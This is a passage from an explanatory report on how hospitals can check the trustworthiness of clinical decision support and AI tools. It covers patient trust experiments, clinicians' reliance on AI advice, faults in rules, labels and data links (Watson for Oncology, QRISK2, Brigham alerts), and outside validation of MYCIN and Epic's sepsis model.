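Tessari and colleagues had experts review the questionnaire and tried it on five patients, but they did not formally test whether it measures what it is meant to measure. They did recruit consecutive patients at a clinic, whereas many surveys reach only people who choose to reply. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* is based on answers from 313 patients of a public hospital, a response rate of 5%. The researchers weighted the answers to resemble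 the hospital's whole patient population. Weighting can correct for having too few young people in the sample, but not for the possibility that people who answer surveys about AI feel more strongly about it than people who don't.

### Experiments on whether a doctor's involvement changes trust

The order in which doctor and software work seems to matter to the public. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 US adults, 62.8% most trusted a diagnosis that a physician made alone. Another 26.7% preferred the physician to decide first and then consult AI. Only 7.8% preferred AI to go first and the physician to check its work, which is the arrangement many hospitals have in mind when they promise human oversight.

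A survey like this asks people to compare the options openly. Experimenters can instead hide the comparison, or present the human role alongside other features so that people have to trade them off. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) took the second approach with 3,000 US adults in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Each person imagined having a rash that an AI model would diagnose from a photograph, then made six choices, each between two possible visits. The researchers randomly varied whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed, who had approved it and what was known about its training data.

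Because the visits varied at random, the effect of a clinician is the difference between how often people chose visits with one and visits without one. That difference was 18.4 percentage points, or roughly 59% against 41%. FDA approval raised the share of people choosing a visit by 11.1 points, and certification by the local hospital raised it by 7.8. Performance had a larger effect. Compared with an AI that did worse than a general practitioner, one that matched a general practitioner raised the share by 19.1 points, and one that beat a specialist raised it by 32.5.

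The experiment doesn't show that patients would give up the clinician in return for a good enough tool, because each figure is an average over all the other features and Bracic and colleagues did not test particular combinations. They also told respondents how accurate the AI was, which real patients rarely learn. They used the clinician's presence to represent human oversight, but the descriptions said only that a clinician was "present during the visit", not that the clinician would check the diagnosis. Some of the 18.4 points may therefore reflect a wish for company or for someone to answer questions.

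*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the check. In two experiments, people in Germany read about four visits to an eye doctor. The doctor worked without AI, with AI that only highlighted features in the images, or with AI that also suggested a diagnosis. Each participant saw only one arrangement, so they could not see what was being compared and adjust their answers to suit it.

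Among the 489 people in the first experiment, average trust in the medical decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Several participants wrote that the doctor should form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, so the researchers tested this on another 570 people. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with highlighting. When the doctor judged the images first, the gap shrank to about 0.18 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

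The way a doctor uses AI can change how much people trust the result. The effects are modest, and in the first experiment people's willingness to follow the medical advice did not differ reliably between the arrangements. The participants were mostly students, and their average age was about 25. Schaffernak and colleagues excluded from the main analysis anyone who couldn't recall how the doctor had used the AI. Real patients may never find out how their doctor used it, so a hospital that adopts the doctor-first order partly to reassure patients will have to tell them about it.

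### Comparing stated trust with correct reliance

A study that compares trust with correct reliance has to include some wrong advice, record each clinician's answer before and after the advice, and ask how much the clinician trusts the tool. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot that asked for a trust rating and a decision to accept or reject the advice on each of 21 invented cases. It did not collect the clinician's own answer first, so nobody can tell whether the advice changed the clinician's answer.

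In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. The dermatologists knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which five of its answers the researchers had made wrong. The 5,352 decisions fall into four groups.

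| Dermatologist's first answer | AI advice | Decisions | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (1%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (almost all) |

The top two rows measure correct reliance. The dermatologists were good at keeping a correct opinion when the AI contradicted it, and very poor at giving up a wrong one. Overall they corrected 142 answers and spoiled 88, a net gain of 54 in 5,352, or 1%. (The scoring is somewhat harsh. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and anything near the middle counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "benign" to "unsure" about a cancer got no credit.)

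Trust as stated in the questionnaire accounted for only 5.8% of the variation in how far dermatologists moved towards the AI's advice. Those who trusted it more were more likely to accept correct advice, but also more likely to drop a correct answer of their own. A hospital that raised trust scores might therefore get more of both. Küper and colleagues' two percentages are much more useful than a trust score because they show which kind of mistake staff are making. These dermatologists needed help reconsidering their own opinions, and a warning about over-reliance might have made their decisions worse.

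Visible reasoning can also win trust that the answers don't deserve. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, tested an OpenAI model, o3, that can search the literature or use a clinical calculator while it works, and that showed these steps to the user. Three physicians assessed it on 315 difficult cases with images. They preferred its reasoning in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. Its final answer was right in only 35%. (The model is old by now, so that figure is no guide to current tools.)

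The physicians also ranked the final answers of three models by how willing they would be to adopt them. They ranked o3 first in 105 of the 110 cases it got right, so they could often recognise a good answer. But they also ranked it first in 49 of the 205 cases it got wrong (23.9%). Almost a third of the o3 answers they ranked first (49 of 154) were therefore wrong.

Yan and colleagues go too far in calling this ranking "behavioral trust" and counting the 49 cases as over-reliance. Nobody treated a patient or changed a decision, and the physicians had to put some answer first even if they disliked all three. The study does show that physicians can approve of a tool's reasoning far more often than its answers are right. Interviewers should keep that in mind when staff say they want to see how a tool reached its conclusion.

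### Whether the check that people want would work

A patient who asks for a doctor to oversee the software usually can't see what the doctor does. A hospital could satisfy the people in Bracic's experiment with a clinician who sits in the room and accepts every output. This would raise their trust without reducing errors.

Even a conscientious expert may not provide the protection people expect. In Küper's study, the AI gave dermatologists wrong advice 1,115 times. They were right in 569 of those cases (51%) before seeing the advice and in 490 (44%) afterwards. Most members of the public would probably be glad to hear that a dermatologist had reviewed the AI's answer, but in these cases more than half of the dermatologists' final answers were wrong.

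People may have other good reasons for wanting a human in the process. The transplant patients wanted a doctor they could reach, and the Jordanian professionals wanted to know who would answer for a mistake. A doctor can meet those expectations without catching any of the tool's errors. When a hospital records that its patients or staff want a person involved, it should also record what they want that person to do. If they want the person to catch the tool's mistakes, the hospital has to test whether the person does so.

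## Checking the human work that goes into the tool

A doctor who reviews a tool's output can't see a wrong laboratory link or a mistyped weight behind it, so a hospital has to check the human work that goes into the tool separately. It can do most of this checking before anyone relies on the tool for a patient.

### Tracing an output back to people

The easiest way to list the human inputs is to take one output for one patient and work backwards.

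1. Write down every fact, rule and cut-off that the software used to produce the output.
2. For each one, name the person or team who supplied it and ask where they got it. Stop only at a measurement, a published source or somebody's judgement.
3. Ask who can change it, and whether the people who run the tool would hear about the change.
4. Repeat the exercise for a patient who should have had an alert and didn't.

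Some of these people will work outside the hospital. In *Building and Maintaining Trust in Clinical Decision Support*, Richardson, Middleton and colleagues name 12 kinds of participant, including the societies that write guidelines, the engineers who turn guidelines into code and the companies that distribute the result. Most of what these outside contributors and the hospital's own staff supply falls under six headings.

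| Input | What people supply | How it fails | How the failure shows | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical rules and code | The conditions for an alert and the program that applies them | Wrong criterion, typing slip, outdated drug code | Absurd alerts, or none | A second clinician reads the rule; another analyst runs test patients |
| Training labels | The answers a model learns from | Too few labellers, shared habits, opinion in place of outcomes | Experts elsewhere disagree | Relabel a sample independently; compare with outcomes |
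| Alert thresholds | The score at which the tool acts | Chosen for other patients or another purpose | Floods of false alarms, or late ones | Replay past cases at several thresholds |
| Local set-up | Links to the hospital's records, codes and units | Codes or units don't match | Believable but wrong scores | Enter the same cases by hand and compare |
| Data entry or prompts | Facts about the patient | Missing, old or mistyped facts | Output that doesn't fit the patient | Compare users' entries with the full case |
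| Upkeep | Updates, repairs, seasonal changes | Nobody has the job, or that person is away | Alerts dwindle or stop | Count alerts daily; rerun test patients after every change |

### Clinical rules and code

Even simple rules break. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faulty alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One reminded doctors to test the thyroid of anyone who had taken amiodarone for at least a year, because this heart-rhythm drug can disrupt the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert. It still worked for patients already on the drug, whose records kept the old code. It could not detect new patients, who had the new code, but none of them was due an alert for a year. The number of daily alerts therefore fell slowly, as old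 patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. One of the researchers found the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed during a demonstration.

The team estimated how many alerts were missing by fitting a trend to the daily counts from normal periods, allowing for weekends, and projecting it across the faulty period. The projection was 33,293 alerts and the actual count was 23,519, so an estimated 9,774 were missing. The number of patients affected was smaller, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

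The researchers then graphed all 201 active alerts and saw that one recommending lead tests for two-year-olds had stopped for 850 days. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, on sex and smoking status, without specifying which values should count, and the software treated both as false for every child. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working. Staff were required to log every change to a rule, but the log had no entry for this rule since 2006. The team had to restore old backup tapes to see what had happened.

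The other two faults produced too many alerts, and users complained quickly. In the first case, an alert suggesting a mammogram appeared in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy after a software upgrade. In the second, the hospital's rule was correct, but it relied on a separate drug-classification service. After a restart, that service listed no drugs in the antiplatelet class, which includes aspirin. The rule then triggered alerts to start antiplatelet treatment in heart patients who were already on it. This fault lasted 19 days despite the prompt complaints.

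Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software in American hospitals. All but two had experienced at least one malfunction, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users, compared with only nine from routine testing. The respondents came from a mailing list and may not be typical. People notice a ridiculous alert much more readily than a missing one, so a hospital that waits for complaints will miss faults like the one in the lead alert.

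Wright, Ai and colleagues later collected 68 cases from 14 American sites in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. The fault had been present since the alert went live in 37 cases and began afterwards in 31. Alerts fired when they shouldn't have in 33 cases and failed to fire in 18, though 18 is probably too low because missing alerts are harder to notice. Testing revealed only five of the 68, but this is weak evidence against testing because the researchers generally left out faults that staff had found and fixed before launch.

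The two most common causes need different checks. In 14 cases, the rule was correct but an analyst built it incorrectly, for instance by typing 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age for chlamydia screening. Test patients aged 15 and 16 would expose that mistake. In 11 cases, the rule itself was wrong. One expert meant to cover all heparins, a family of blood thinners, but listed only the codes for the older, unfractionated kind. A software tester would have passed this rule because the program did what the expert had written. Another clinician has to find this kind of error by reading the rule and asking which patients it leaves out.

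More detail doesn't always make a rule safer. Greenes (2014) points out in *Features of Computer-Based Clinical Decision Support* that simple rules ignore circumstances that affect whether an alert matters, while specific rules need more data and maintenance. For example, a rule about inhaled fluticasone, a steroid, also fired for the nasal spray because nobody had restricted it by route. Adding the route stops the false alerts but gives someone another list to keep correct. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) describe nine faults connected with such lists in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, including false and missing alerts.

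Past prescribing errors make good test cases. In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, pharmacists re-entered past erroneous orders into a test copy of a children's prescribing system and recorded whether the software guarded against them. A hospital should also run some dummy patients through the live system, because seven of the 68 malfunctions arose when staff moved rules between copies of the software. Some organisations, however, had a policy against testing in the live system.

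### Training labels and Watson for Oncology

In a model that learns from examples, much of the human judgement is in the labels, the answers that developers give it to learn from. Peek, Capurro and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Gap* that such systems capture subtle patterns in medical practice but can also copy its errors and biases. To check the labels, a hospital has to find out who supplied them and on what grounds.

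IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted cancer treatments into preferred options, alternatives and options to avoid. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of an investigation by the news site STAT, reported that these recommendations came from a couple of dozen physicians at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. The system searched the literature only for background reading to go with them. IBM stressed in its marketing how much data the system had taken in, and some users didn't know where the recommendations came from. A surgeon in Florida described Watson to patients as a worldwide consultation.

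STAT's reporters watched three cancer specialists train the system on bladder cancer. The doctors had to decide what it should recommend when the disease persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy, and one said nobody could know without evidence whether an option should be marked green. They had to choose anyway, and a colour based on their best guess would look the same as one based on large trials. The training also took no account of whether patients given a particular treatment had survived.

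A year later, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described internal IBM slides. According to the slides, one or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer, using invented patients. IBM used 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and chose these numbers without statistical advice. In one example, Watson recommended a combination including bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a system test and not a real patient's treatment, and the slides contain no reports of harm to patients.

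The hospital said it used invented cases because cancer treatment changes so fast that the system would learn outdated care from old records. That is a fair point, but it makes the choice of doctors matter even more, because they supply both the cases and the treatments for them.

Researchers mostly tested Watson by asking whether other doctors agreed with it. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, found 26 such studies, in which agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Low agreement could mean that Watson was wrong, that the local doctors were wrong, or that the recommended drug wasn't available in that country. Even when agreement was high, the reason could be only that the doctors shared the trainers' habits. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*,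 one of three breast cancer experts had once worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, and that expert agreed with Watson's preferred option most often, at 84% against 75%. This hints at shared habits, although chance could explain a gap of that size.

Evaluators normally begin by comparing a system with the clinical knowledge its makers put into it. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, a Dutch study, compared Watson with national guidelines instead, because Watson had no specification. This comparison can reveal an odd recommendation but not its source.

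A buyer should therefore ask how many people labelled each case, whether they worked independently, and whether anyone compared their labels with a biopsy or the patient's later course. Raw agreement between labellers can flatter them. If two doctors each call 90% of scans normal, they will agree on 82% of scans by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Suppose they actually agree on 85%. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

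(0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

On this scale 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, so these two doctors are poor guides for a model.

Bad labels also distort the accuracy figure. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a tool that copies all the labellers' mistakes will score 100%, and a tool that is always right will score 95%.

### Thresholds, local set-up and the QRISK2 error

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and British GPs use it to help decide whom to offer statins. The company ClinRisk developed it, and another company, TPP, built it into SystmOne, a record system for GP practices. In April 2016 TPP discovered that the built-in calculator was getting some scores wrong. TPP told Digital Health that some clinical codes had been missing from the tool before TPP integrated it (*QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients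 affected*, 2016). There were also mistakes in translating between QRISK2's codes and SystmOne's.

The fault was in the connection to the patient's record. Geddes (2016) explained in a letter to practices, *In full: Advice from NHS to practices affected by QRISK2 IT error*, that scores could be wrong when the calculator took its data automatically from the record. The mapping error did not affect the score if a GP cleared the form and typed in the same facts, and it did not affect the online version. Studies of QRISK2's accuracy could not have found the problem, because it existed only inside SystmOne.

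Scores may have been wrong since 2009. TPP estimated that the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, about 100 per practice, but the MHRA (2016), Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, judged the overall risk to them low. Many patients could be affected at low overall risk because most of the errors were small, and a small error matters mainly near a treatment threshold. British guidance recommends statins when the risk exceeds 10% and lifestyle changes are ineffective or unsuitable. A patient whose true risk of 10.5% appears as 9.5% may therefore go without a statin, while a patient whose true risk of 25% appears as 26% will get the same advice as before.

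Correcting the software didn't settle what to do about past decisions. TPP recalculated the scores from current records, so a changed score could reflect the old error, the patient's age or the effect of treatment. For patients already on statins whose new score fell below 10%, nobody could say what the correct untreated score would have been. The NHS advised doctors to explain this uncertainty and let the patient choose whether to stay on the drug.

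To look for such a fault, staff can have the tool fill in its fields automatically from a set of records, then enter the same facts by hand and compare the scores. They should choose the records by diagnosis, because a mapping error may affect only a few codes. If an error affects 2% of patients, a random sample of 50 records has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing it.

Thresholds need a separate check, since a correct score can still trigger the wrong action. Until 2014 the statin threshold was 20%, and lowering it to 10% changed the advice for everyone whose risk fell between the two, without any change to the formula. A hospital can test the threshold for a deterioration alarm on old cases. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 past patients, 20 became critically ill. At a threshold of 0.75, the model raises 30 alarms and catches 12 of the 20 patients. At 0.5, it raises 90 alarms and catches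 17. The lower threshold catches five more patients but adds 55 false alarms, and clinicians have to decide whether their ward can answer them. They shouldn't accept a supplier's default threshold without checking it, as hospitals learned when outsiders tested a widely used sepsis model from the record-system company Epic.

### Data entry and prompts

Even a well-built tool can fail when someone gives it the wrong facts. Many kidney-dose rules use the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which estimates how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine, a waste product, each minute:

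clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg × a constant for the patient's sex ÷ creatinine in the blood

If a nurse types a weight in pounds into a box meant for kilograms, the estimated clearance comes out at 2.2 times its true value. A patient with a true clearance of 25 millilitres a minute appears to have 55, with no warning. Software changes can cause the same kind of error. In one of the 68 malfunctions, the internal unit for weight changed from pounds to kilograms, and rules that used weight misfired. Testers should try wrong units, empty boxes and words where a number belongs, such as a laboratory's note that a blood sample was spoiled.

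A screen's layout can also lead people to make mistakes, for example when two strengths of a drug appear next to each other in a list. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis, separates errors that the user interface encourages from errors in the decision support itself. The distinction helps a hospital decide whether to retrain the nurse or redesign the screen.

Bean and colleagues measured how much depends on a chatbot's user in a randomised experiment with 1,298 members of the British public, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Each participant read medical scenarios from a set of ten and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

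| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. The drop of more than 60 points in naming conditions occurred because some users left out details the model needed and some didn't adopt its correct suggestions. The figure therefore measures dependence on all of the user's work, from writing the prompt to reading the answer. The participants were acting out written cases, whereas real patients know their own symptoms better but may be frightened and have no tidy description to work from.

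All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much better at diagnosis. A stronger model might also get more information from a vague user by asking good questions, so the gap may no longer be 60 points. Newer tests of the software alone can't show how large it is now. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that the form of a test affects how often consumer health chatbots appear to misjudge urgency, but its experiments involved no human participants. A hospital that plans to offer patients a chatbot should recruit some of them to try it in their own words, and compare their results with the model's answers to the full case. It should save the conversations to see whether a patient left out the crucial symptom or ignored good advice.

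### Upkeep

Someone has to keep these inputs correct after launch. At one hospital, a staff member switched on a flu-vaccine reminder by hand each season. In two separate years that person was on leave, and the reminder stayed off. Watson's trainers had a harder job. Their leader, Mark Kris, told STAT that one conference presentation had changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. He said the system couldn't change that quickly because people had to add the literature and new cases.

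Changes in medical advice, working practices, software and hospital policy can cause an alert to malfunction, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. Few people who make such changes will be thinking about the alert. For example, the pharmacy may add a new brand of an old drug without knowing that a monitoring rule lists the brands by name. The people who maintain drug and laboratory codes therefore need a list of the rules that use those codes.

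A daily count of alerts is a cheap safeguard. Wright and colleagues describe a hospital that sent its imaging orders to an outside service for advice on whether each scan was appropriate. The connection failed for four days, and no user complained. Automated monitoring caught the fault because the alerts had dropped from over 1,000 a day to none. A count wouldn't have caught the amiodarone fault nearly so soon, since that decline took years, so the hospital also needs to rerun its test patients whenever a code or a piece of software changes. (Performance can drift even when nobody changes anything, because the patients do.)

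### Why five good parts can make a weaker whole

Suppose a tool depends on five human-supplied parts: a rule, a drug list, a laboratory link, a weight and a threshold. Each is right in 99% of cases, and they fail independently, which means that a fault in one makes a fault in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all five are right for a given patient is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

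So in about 49 of every 1,000 cases at least one part is wrong, although an audit of any single part would find only 10 errors. With 20 such parts, all would be right in 82% of cases. These figures don't measure the tool's reliability, because a weight that is wrong by a kilogram will rarely change a dose, and a tool can give bad advice even when every part is right if the medical evidence behind its rule is poor.

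Parts do not fail independently when their faults share a cause. In one of the 68 malfunctions, an engineer corrected a list of codes for coronary artery disease to repair one rule and broke another rule that used the same list. Several faults can also affect the same patient. Someone who arrives unconscious from another town may have no medication list, a guessed weight and no recent kidney test.

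Shared causes of failure increase the share of cases in which all five parts are right. That share would be 99% if the parts always failed together and 95% if no two ever did. Independent failures give a result close to the 95% minimum. But shared causes undermine double-checking. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will both miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent. If both work from the same wrong weight, the second may miss everything the first did.

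The 99% figure also describes some parts better than others. Typing errors affect scattered patients, but a laboratory link usually either works for every patient or fails for every patient until somebody repairs it. "99% right" might therefore describe 100 hospitals, one of which has an alert that doesn't work at all. The average doesn't help that hospital, which needs to test its own link.

### A one-page record for a kidney-dose alert

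The results of these checks should fit on a page that a busy clinician can read. Richardson and colleagues recommend that shared decision-support files include the date of the last evidence review, known limitations and a history of changes. The record below, for an invented hospital in December 2026, adds a named owner and the effect of an error. The alert covers metformin and enoxaparin (a blood-thinning injection), both of which the kidneys clear. It has no training labels because it follows a written rule.

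| Input | Owner | Last check | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and threshold: warn if kidney function is below 30 ml/min | Lead kidney pharmacist | 14 September: second pharmacist compared it with current guidance | Wrong advice for patients near the cut-off |
| Drug list, including combination tablets | Pharmacy systems team | 2 November: team compared it with the full hospital drug list | No warning for anyone prescribed a missing product |
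| Link to the kidney test, and its units | Laboratory IT lead | 2 November: 12 dummy patients in the live system gave the expected results | No warnings at all, or warnings for everyone |
| Oldest kidney test the alert will accept: 3 months | Consultant kidney doctor | 14 September: pharmacist replayed 200 past orders | Too long: false reassurance. Too short: needless blood tests |
| Patient's weight, for enoxaparin | Ward sister | 20 October: staff reweighed 40 patients | Pounds entered as kilograms can hide kidney failure |
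| Upkeep: daily alert count, and tests after each software change | Pharmacy systems team, with a named deputy | 30 November: deputy ran the tests alone | A silent fault lasts until someone happens to notice |

Each entry under "last check" should describe a test that somebody ran, because an owner's assurance that nothing has changed is weak evidence. The staff who kept the Boston hospital's log could have given that assurance about the lead alert throughout the 850 days it was broken. The hospital's software also recorded edits automatically, but a fault in that record kept the researchers from reconstructing the sequence of changes. Whoever tests the alert should therefore make a small, harmless edit and confirm that the software records it.

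## Having the tool validated by peers and outsiders

A hospital can confirm that every rule, code and weight in a tool is correct and still not know whether the tool gives good advice. To find out, it needs people who did not build the tool to test it as a whole. Suppliers call a tool "validated" on four different grounds, so a buyer should ask which one they mean.

| Kind of validation | Example for a sepsis alarm | What a good result justifies |
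|---|---|---|
| Endorsement by colleagues | The head of intensive care recommends it | Putting it on the list of tools to test |
| Agreement with expert judgement | Specialists reading the same records pick out the same patients | Believing that it matches what those specialists would do |
| Accuracy against an independent outcome | Alarms come before infections that the laboratory later confirms | Relying on its output, for similar patients, as far as its error rate allows |
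| Benefit to patients | Fewer patients die on wards that have the alarm than on similar wards without it | Using it in the way the trial did |

Endorsement is the easiest form of validation to get, and clinicians take it seriously. The Swedish primary care doctors interviewed for *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system* (Helenason, Ekström and colleagues, 2024) thought that dermatologists' approval would help them trust a melanoma tool, but they also wanted good clinical trials.

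A tool that succeeds on one of these grounds may still fail on the next. It can agree with experts who are wrong, and an accurate alarm doesn't help patients if it comes too late or nobody responds to it.

### The blinded test of MYCIN

Doctors never took up MYCIN, a rule-based program of the 1970s, but the way its developers tested it is still worth copying. In an earlier study of its advice on blood infections, the evaluators knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, designed a test to deal with both problems. The task was to choose drugs for meningitis before the laboratory had identified the organism.

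A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The team ran a written summary of each case through MYCIN and gave the same summaries to five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Adding the treatment the patient had received made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions wrote their own prescription for each case and rated each of the ten as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and nobody told the evaluators that a computer had written one of them.

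| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
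| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but by only two ratings out of 80, and it tied with the county hospital's doctors on the number of cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment. The safe conclusion is that it chose about as well as Stanford's specialists on these ten cases. Its 65% score would have looked poor without the human scores for comparison. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, so leading experts rejected nearly half of what their peers prescribed. A supplier who quotes an agreement rate should therefore also report how often experts agree with one another on the same cases.

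The last column is based on the organism the laboratory eventually found, and it doesn't match the ratings very well. The highest-rated specialist missed a treatable infection, while the lowest-rated one missed none. But the laboratory result alone is too lenient a test. The county hospital's doctors also missed nothing, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues needed the experts to notice overtreatment and the laboratory to show whether the drugs would have worked.

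Ten cases are very few, since a program that missed one infection in four would still miss none in ten cases about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Yu and colleagues mentioned wider testing on several hundred cases, but they left open whether MYCIN would help patients or whether doctors would accept it. They also gave the program tidy summaries, so their test could not show how well it would do with facts typed in by a busy doctor.

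### What an agreement rate hides

Cohen's kappa, which corrected for chance to show how little two labellers really agreed, is just as useful for comparing a tool with an expert. Suppose a tool and a pharmacist review the same 200 repeat prescription requests, and each approves 90% of them. They agree on 170, or 85%.

| | Pharmacist approves | Pharmacist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool approves** | 165 | 15 |
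| **Tool rejects** | 15 | 5 |

These are the same percentages as for the two labellers, so chance alone would again produce 82% agreement. The tool and the pharmacist exceeded that by only 3 percentage points out of a possible 18, so kappa is about 0.17.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the tool and the pharmacist had each approved half of the requests, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. A hospital therefore shouldn't compare kappas from places with very different approval rates, and should ask for all four numbers in the table. In this example, the tool approved 15 of the 20 requests that the pharmacist rejected, which is more alarming than a reader would expect from either summary figure. Readers of the physician-agreement figures from Utah's pilot of autonomous prescribing need the same breakdown.

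Agreement statistics can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. If new evidence shows that a drug combination is unsafe, but the tool's rules and the pharmacist's training both predate it, they will approve the same dangerous prescriptions, and kappa could be 1. A second pharmacist from the same department will probably approve them too. To find the mistake, the hospital needs evidence that doesn't come from their opinions, such as a laboratory culture, a biopsy or the patient's later course. Failing that, it can ask an expert who trained elsewhere.

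### Outside tests of the Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic, an American health-records software company, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

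The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. According to the summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were right. In 1,000 hospital stays, there would be roughly 70 cases of sepsis. The model would catch 23, miss 47, and raise about 170 false alarms.

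Epic's own analysis had been more favourable. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise after doctors had already suspected an infection and begun treating it. Readers of an accuracy figure need to know which outcome the testers chose and whether the prediction came early enough to be useful.

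Michigan's result didn't hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several illnesses.

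In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues' *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

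| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score (0 to 100) at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis patients left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Its AUCs were also in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, so this time the outside test supported the developer's figures. But staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could also miss many cases if its patients were more like Michigan's.

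The bottom row affects how to read the 60%, which excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. The researchers left them out because Epic advises against using the score in that hour until there is a blood count. These patients were 30% of those with sepsis at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning for 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis patients.

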